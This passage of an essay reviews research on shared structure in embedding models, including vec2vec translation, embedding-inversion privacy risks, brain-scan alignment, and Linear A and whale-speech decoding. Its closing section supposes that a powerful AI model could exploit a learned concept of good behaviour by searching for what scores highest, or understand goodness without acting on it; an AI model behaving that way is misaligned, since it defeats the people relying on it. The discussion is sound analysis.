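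The fourth goal builds the hypothesis into the training, since it assumes that similarities are the same in both models. The result is still not circular, because Jha and colleagues tested the translators on true pairs, and the translated vectors would end up in the wrong places if the assumption were badly wrong.

### Where it works and where it fails

For each translator, Jha and colleagues drew two non-overlapping sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. Each model embedded only one set. They tested each translator on new passages by checking whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. They also tested the translators, without retraining, on 8,192 medical records. The table gives top-1 accuracy for six of the 20 combinations.

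| Translation | Wikipedia-based passages, untranslated | Wikipedia-based passages, vec2vec | Medical records, untranslated | Medical records, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

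GTE, E5 and Stella all started from BERT, an older language model, and their vectors match almost perfectly before any translation. On medical records, translating from GTE to E5 makes the match much worse. The six combinations within this family are therefore little evidence for the method. The other 14 are stronger evidence, because their untranslated vectors score zero and vec2vec scores between 0.82 and 1.00. A random guess would be right once in 8,192 tries, so these models must share a lot of structure. Jha and colleagues also translated between GTE and a Qwen model 37 times its size, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.88 among 1,024 candidates.

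The method works much less well on text unlike its training data. Even where top-1 accuracy on medical records is 0.01, the correct record ranks well above the middle of the list on average. Some structure therefore carries over, but not enough to identify a patient's record.

Results are also mixed for CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. Translating text embeddings from CLIP to Granite scores 0.72, but translating between CLIP and GTE scores 0.00 in both directions. Morris writes in the essay that it "seems clear" such a mapping can be learned for CLIP-like models, which is too confident given these numbers.

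Training needs a lot of data and often fails. The translator from GTE to GTR scored 0.01 when trained on 10,000 GTE embeddings and 0.81 when trained on 50,000. Because of the frequent failures, Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs for each pair of models. In a separate check with a fixed training budget, only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% accuracy. An attacker without paired embeddings could not measure accuracy, so they would need another way to recognise the good runs.

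The translated vectors also only approximate the real ones, even when accuracy is high. From Granite to GTR, the average cosine similarity between them is 0.80. That is close enough to pick out one passage among 8,192 when most of the others are about something else, but finding the right passage would be harder in a database with many near-duplicates.

### What a stolen database gives away

To see whether the translations reveal private information, Jha and colleagues embedded 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and translated the vectors. They then ran an existing inverter, which needs no training for a particular embedding model, on the translated vectors. For the best pairs of models, the output revealed information about up to 80% of the emails.

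GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, was given each original with its reconstruction and judged, yes or no, whether the reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. Even a small leak counted. For an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval", the reconstruction mentioned an "upcoming expense statement" and a garbled date. An intruder would learn that the email was about expenses, which may well be sensitive, but could not read it. The 80% is therefore not comparable with the 92% of sentences that vec2text recovered word for word.

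The privacy risk depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Someone who can query the embedding model can recover many short texts exactly. In a test on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of the real ones, Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names. Someone who has only the vectors and knows only that they represent English text can currently hope to recover only topics and fragments. Hiding which model produced the vectors is still poor protection, because better translators would remove it. Secretly rotating the vectors would not help much either, because rotation leaves the distances between them unchanged.

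Morris and colleagues conclude that companies should guard embeddings as carefully as the text itself. This is sensible advice, although the essay goes too far in calling the two equivalent, since exact recovery declines quickly as texts get longer. Small changes to the vectors can also help protect the text. Adding a little random noise cut the reconstruction score by 87% and search quality by only 2%. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number to 8 bits cut the score for one dataset from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, with no loss in search quality. But these tests used inverters trained on unaltered vectors, and an attacker who trained on altered ones might do better.

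### Evidence or proof?

Jha and colleagues call their conjecture the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained with the same objective and modality, but on different data and with different architectures, converge to a universal latent space, and that a program can learn to translate between their representations without paired data. The claim about translation makes it stronger than the original hypothesis. It is also narrower, because the original covers models with different objectives and modalities. So even complete success with text embeddings would not show that image models and language models converge.

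Jha and colleagues sometimes write that the strong hypothesis "holds in practice" and sometimes that their findings are "compelling evidence" for it in text models. In the essay, Morris calls the first successful translations "proof", but near the end he writes of "strong evidence" and says that "things are still brittle." The later wording is better, because a handful of embedding models cannot prove a claim about neural networks in general, and the failures with CLIP show that the method does not yet work for every pair. Morris also leaves out the condition about objective and modality, so a reader could easily think the result covers chatbots and image generators, which Jha and colleagues did not test.

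### A simpler translator

Some of the brittleness came from the method and not from the embeddings. In October 2025, Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a procedure much closer to the triangle example:

1. Subtract the average vector from each set and scale all vectors to length 1.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters and compute the similarities between the cluster centres.
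3. Find the matching of centres under which the two tables of similarities agree best. Because a single attempt is unreliable, repeat the clustering and matching 30 times.
4. Describe every vector by its similarities to the matched centres, and pair it with the average of the 50 vectors in the other set whose descriptions are most alike.
5. Compute the rotation or reflection that best fits these approximate pairs, apply it, find new neighbours and repeat.

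Dar used 60,000 passages for training and testing combined, while vec2vec used two million for training alone. A run of Dar's method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 combinations. For E5 to GTR, vec2vec's weakest combination, it rose from 0.82 to 0.96. Results hardly varied between runs, although GTE and GTR needed 30 clusters instead of 20.

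This is better evidence for shared structure than vec2vec itself, because a neural translator can bend and stretch a space to make it fit, while Dar's final map is linear and close to a rotation. Morris leaves open what "the same" means, and Dar's result suggests that for these text models, on this kind of text, it means roughly the same up to a rotation. The match is still far from exact, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.71 after translation. Removing the average vector makes these figures lower than vec2vec's, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Dar repeated only the main experiment, on Natural Questions, so we don't yet know whether the simpler method also works better on medical records or CLIP.

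### Translating between brains

Morris begins his essay with the idea that people's brains contain very similar models of the world. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla tested a version of this idea in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (May 2026), using brain scans from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. For each person separately, they trained a program to turn the scans into embeddings, giving similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph. They then used Dar's method to find rotations between the people's embeddings, using no photograph that more than one of them had seen.

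The researchers tested the rotations on scans of 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. A translated scan was closest to the other person's scan of the same photograph 78% of the time, and 82% after the researchers combined the rotations into one shared space. Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. Learning the rotation from paired scans gave 88%, so working without pairs reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The researchers also chose among candidate rotations without using any pairs, by checking that translating through a third person gave nearly the same result as translating directly.

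This is much better evidence than "Mussolini or Bread" that people organise what they see in similar ways, but it covers only vision. Everyone's embeddings also came from the same design of program, trained for the same goal, which may account for part of the similarity. The matching was accurate even though the geometry was not identical, with an average correlation of only 0.63 between two people's sets of distances. Models could likewise differ considerably despite the near-perfect scores of vec2vec and its successor.

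Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also compared the brain embeddings with four AI models, this time using paired data. The best model identified the right scan 29% of the time with a map restricted to something like a rotation, and the best result with a less restricted linear map was 51%. Even with paired data, the AI models matched people much less closely than people matched each other.

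## Does the shared structure come from the world, and could it translate whale speech?

Models from different teams could resemble each other because they learn about the same world, or because they learn from the same human writing. Morris favours the first explanation. In the Hacker News thread on his essay, a reader called lsy argued for the second, using a sentence from Morris's illustration of embedding inversion. The sentence is about Mage, an American racehorse born in April 2020 that won the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and lsy asked what its plausible counterpart in whale song would be. In lsy's view, Kentucky, its Derby, the Gregorian calendar and horse breeds are human inventions that became important through accidents of history, and models know about them because their developers all train on "the same pile" of text.

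Human inventions such as the Kentucky Derby are part of the world, and it is a fact that Mage won the race. But a learner with no access to human culture would have no reason to represent the Derby, so a match between two models' vectors for it isn't evidence of a structure that any intelligent being would find.

Another reader, benlivengood, replied that Hellenistic Greek has no counterpart for the sentence either, and that its speakers would need a glossary. benlivengood thought large language models probably know enough to explain a racehorse from physics upwards, "given a foothold of some common ground". This is plausible, but an explanation can build up new ideas step by step. vec2vec is meant to work without that common ground, and it only maps a vector to a place in the other model's space, which is little use if nothing there corresponds to it.

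Under both explanations, models trained on the internet should resemble each other, so more experiments on such models can't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare models trained on the writings of societies that had little contact. If their representations still matched, shared text could not be the reason. If the match weakened as the texts overlapped less, even though they described the same things, shared text would explain much of the match. Jha and colleagues used different passages for each model when they trained their translators, but they couldn't control what text the embedding models had learned from.

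Similar training methods may also contribute to the shared structure. ThinkBeat asked, *Will AI models over time converge into the same system?* A reader called andy99 blamed a lack of diversity in both methods and data, and thought that a sufficiently different group could build a different model. Shi and colleagues give some support to the point about methods, having found that weight decay can determine whether two simple networks match.

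### Shared structure without Plato

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that embeddings of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure, but deny that it reveals what reality is fundamentally like. They separate five claims:

1. Embeddings of different kinds of data share a structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
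4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Shared structure can exist without growing, and it can be accurate about dogs and tables without describing fundamental reality. Ramidi and Scharp defend the existence of shared structure, reject the claim about fundamental reality and take no position on the other claims.

Dragons are their first counterexample. In English text, "dragon" has a vector close to "serpent" and "monster", and in Portuguese text the word for dragon is close to *serpente* and *monstro*. Pictures of dragons are also close to pictures of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so the match must come from the stories and pictures that people share. The idealised world of Huh and colleagues excludes this case, because every text or picture in it corresponds to exactly one event. If a defender counted the telling of a dragon story as an event,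 the "reality" on which models converge would include whatever people like to write about, which is close to lsy's point.

Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe people's reactions as much as the world. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Whether one day is "twice as hot" as another can depend on the scale, since 10 and 5 degrees Celsius are 50 and 41 degrees Fahrenheit. Many philosophers doubt that "good" and "ought" describe the world at all, and many who disagree think goodness depends on something more basic.

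Ramidi and Scharp also use a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, a thing is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet we expect later ones to be green. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition has two parts, but which concept is simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before 2050, green otherwise) would need a two-part definition of "green", as grue if observed before 2050 and bleen if not. Our ordinary categories might therefore look as contrived as "grue" when defined in terms of whatever is fundamental. The puzzle also weakens the argument of Huh and colleagues that training favours simple solutions, since what is simple for a network may depend on its design.

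These are good arguments against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues probably don't make it. Ramidi and Scharp infer it from the allegory of the cave, while the model Huh and colleagues present describes how often events occur together. Morris comes closer to making the claim when he writes of a single true model that "perfectly reflects the reality in which we live".

Ramidi and Scharp's simpler explanation is that things people experience together also occur together in what they write, photograph and record. They quote the researcher Anders Søgaard's example of a hiking trip, which people tend to describe with words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping". On this account, the world shapes the embeddings, but only as humans experience it. Photographs also reflect human perception, because ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, from about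 380 to 780 nanometres, and people usually take pictures from human eye level.

Ramidi and Scharp propose testing how far the shared structure extends beyond human experience by comparing embeddings from different cultures, and by comparing human data with brain recordings from other primates. There is a little evidence from other primates. Cichy and colleagues found that human and macaque brains respond in similar patterns to the same 92 pictures of objects, though macaques are close relatives of ours.

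Another proposal is to simulate a world whose structure researchers know, and to generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from it. They could then add noise to one kind of data, or leave parts of it out, and see whether separately trained models still recover that structure. This is the most promising of the tests because researchers can change the world and its descriptions independently.

### Two languages with no words in common

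Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, ran a similar but simpler experiment. Its world is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained a small Transformer on two artificial languages at once, both describing the same 113 numbers but sharing no symbols.

When the languages contained only addition, the models learned to add almost perfectly in both. Yet the vectors for the same answer in the two languages were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. The languages still shared a structure, since their answers occupied nearly the same few dimensions of the model's space, with an overlap of 0.94, compared with 0.21 for randomly chosen dimensions.

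A clock with only five numbers, 0 to 4, shows why. Suppose that someone doubles every number, wrapping around at 5:

| Original number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Doubling each number turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 1, which is correct because 6 wraps around to 1. Every other sum also stays correct, since doubling two numbers doubles their total. So someone who knows only the sums in a foreign language can't tell whether one of its symbols means 1 or 2. The equilateral triangle is ambiguous in the same way.

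Even zero is uncertain, because the models store the symbols for inputs and answers separately. Adding 1 to every input and 2 to every answer turns 2 + 3 = 0 into 3 + 4 = 2, which is also correct. Subtraction identifies zero, since any number minus itself is zero, but doubling every number still rearranges the rest while keeping the equations correct. A third operation, picking the larger of two numbers, rules out doubling, because "the larger of 2 and 3 is 3" would become "the larger of 4 and 1 is 1", which is false. With 113 numbers, addition alone allows 12,656 relabellings, addition with subtraction allows 112, and addition with the larger-of-two operation allows only the correct one.

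The trained models followed this pattern closely:

| Operations in both languages | Similarity of matching answers: zero | Similarity of matching answers: other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Addition and larger of two | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Teaching addition twice, as two separate tasks, left the average similarity at 0.003, so extra training was not the cause. The match also affected what the models could do. Riemenschneider and Frank taught each model, in one language only, to recognise sums equal to a given number, then tested it in the other language, where guessing would score 50%. Models that knew addition and subtraction scored 81% for sums equal to 0 but only 52% for sums equal to 1. Models that knew the larger-of-two operation instead of subtraction scored 78% for sums equal to 0 and 77% for sums equal to 1.

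This partly supports Morris against lsy, since a shared world made two languages match without any shared words. However, both languages were inside a single network, which had trained on the same selection of sums in each, so both recorded exactly the same facts. Reading an answer in one language directly with the other's symbols also worked only 12.5% of the time in the best condition, compared with 0.9% by chance. The experiment also shows that, besides describing a shared world, the texts must contain relations that rule out the wrong matchings.

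### From Finnish to Linear A

Morris ends the essay cautiously, writing that it is "not obvious whether we can map between languages with high fidelity", and that if we can, we "may be able to" decode Linear A or translate whale speech.

For well-documented human languages, researchers had partly succeeded by 2018. As Ramidi and Scharp recount, Lample and colleagues took word vectors learned separately in two languages and trained a map between them against a discriminator, much as vec2vec does. They used the map to generate a makeshift dictionary, then used that dictionary to refine the map. They also corrected for "hubs", words that appear by chance among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated words. For pairs such as English and Italian, the word-for-word translations were as good as or better than those of methods that start from a real dictionary.

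Adversarial training was unreliable here too, so Artetxe and colleagues instead made a first guess from each word's pattern of similarities to other words and refined it step by step. This worked even for English and Finnish, which are unrelated.

These successes are in translating single words, which is much easier than translating whole sentences faithfully. English, Italian and Finnish speakers also write enormous amounts about much the same modern world, unlike the Minoans.

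Morris's caption describes Linear A as "an ancient Greek text", but it is a script that the Minoans of Crete used from about 1800 to 1450 BC, and its language is unknown. Linear B is the script that records Greek. The Mycenaeans adapted it from Linear A, and the architect Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026).

About 1,400 Linear A inscriptions are readable, and their roughly 7,400 signs would fit on two typed pages. vec2vec was trained on two million passages, and even Dar's simpler method used 60,000. Even if every inscription counted as a passage, though the average one has only about five signs, there would be far too few. vec2vec also translates only between existing embedding models, so someone would first have to train a model of Minoan, and two pages are far too little text for that.

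Every deciphered ancient language needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative, according to Stuff South Africa's *Cracking the code* (2026). Alice Kober, and later Ventris, who built on her work, learned a lot about Linear B from the positions of its signs and the ways they changed, but the script turned out to record a language scholars already knew. Linear A has partial anchors. It shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B, so experts can guess the sounds of much of it, and they can read its numbers and its signs for goods such as wheat, figs and wine.

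But many of the Linear A inscriptions are inventories, which contain few of the relations that could rule out wrong meanings for the other words. Riemenschneider and Frank expect matching to be less reliable for rarely mentioned things and for languages with little text, and Linear A is an extreme case of both.

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. Experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim when AI Clambake reported it. The article's author knows Di Mino socially. In a December article for Arkeonews about the Phaistos Disk, another undeciphered inscription from Crete, Altuntaş (2026) still described the Minoan language as lost. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) covers a similar controversy over a preprint that claims to have decoded the script of the ancient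 Indus civilisation. AI may well help decipher Linear A, for instance by testing possible readings against known languages, but that would be closer to Ventris's work than to vec2vec.

### Whales and Wittgenstein's lion

Whales are a more hopeful case in one respect, because researchers can keep recording them. Morris mentions Project CETI, a large effort to decode whale speech. But in the Hacker News thread on the essay, coffeecoders called the idea of translating it "a huge stretch", arguing that AI is good at human language because it has billions of texts grounded in shared experience, and that we have nothing like that for whales.

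The reader klank brought up the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. On klank's reading, words get their meaning from the physical lives of those who use them, so we could not understand a lion until we shared some experience with it. UltraSane answered that we should understand common concepts such as hunger, tiredness and pain. godelski, who trains cats, reported understanding them fairly well. klank replied that this works because cats and people are both mammals, and that being a lion involves something more. Another reader, groby_b, defended Morris, arguing that if a common structure underlies all languages, a translator may not need the context.

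Both sides can be right about different parts of a lion's vocabulary. Lions get hungry, so some of what they communicate should have a human counterpart, and klank's view allows for more once there is shared experience. But partial overlap is a serious problem for a method like vec2vec, which needs two spaces of nearly the same shape. If whale calls and human text are mainly about things the other species never notices or encounters, the matching parts will be small and nothing will indicate which parts match. Researchers could limit the comparison to human text about swimming, food and family, but they would then be guessing what the whale calls are about.

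Knowing what a few calls mean would help a great deal. Biologists can play a recorded call to wild animals and watch how they react. If they go looking for an animal in distress, the call is probably a cry for help. Each experiment like this pairs a call with a likely meaning. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues in which a learner had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to words and pictures it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and 90% with 83, where guessing would give 50%. The words and pictures were human ones, so whale calls would be harder, but starting with some known pairs seems better than starting with none.

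### Would shared concepts make AI easier to align?

If models do share our concepts, this might help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Researchers could build a tool that identifies concepts in one model and use it on others. They might even find a model's concept of good behaviour and use it to guide the model. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL, reports that the Platonic hypothesis raised such hopes. But Gröger says in the article that models can still differ significantly in how they represent the world as a whole, and that this matters for alignment.

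Several writers on AI safety argue that the hope would be premature even if the similarity were greater. If models resemble us because they learn from human text and photographs, the resemblance may fade when developers train them in other ways, such as on simulations or by trial and error. Interpretability researchers may also overestimate the resemblance, because a unit that detects curves is easier to recognise than one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which may well be peculiar to its model.

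Agreement on ordinary inputs can also hide a large difference in concepts. An image classifier and a person will both call a photograph of an apple an apple. But someone can search for a pattern of faint noise that, when added to the photograph, makes the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence, while a person still sees an apple.

Classifiers that process each picture at several resolutions at once are harder to fool, and the changes that do fool them make sense to people. For instance, altering a picture of an elephant so that the classifier labels it a dinosaur gives the elephant green skin and spikes. Models can therefore learn human-like concepts, but whether they do depends on how engineers build them as well as on their data. A model's concept of good behaviour could similarly match ours in everyday cases but fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest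 on it.

A model could also understand goodness perfectly well and not act on it. People who behave selfishly usually know what altruism is.
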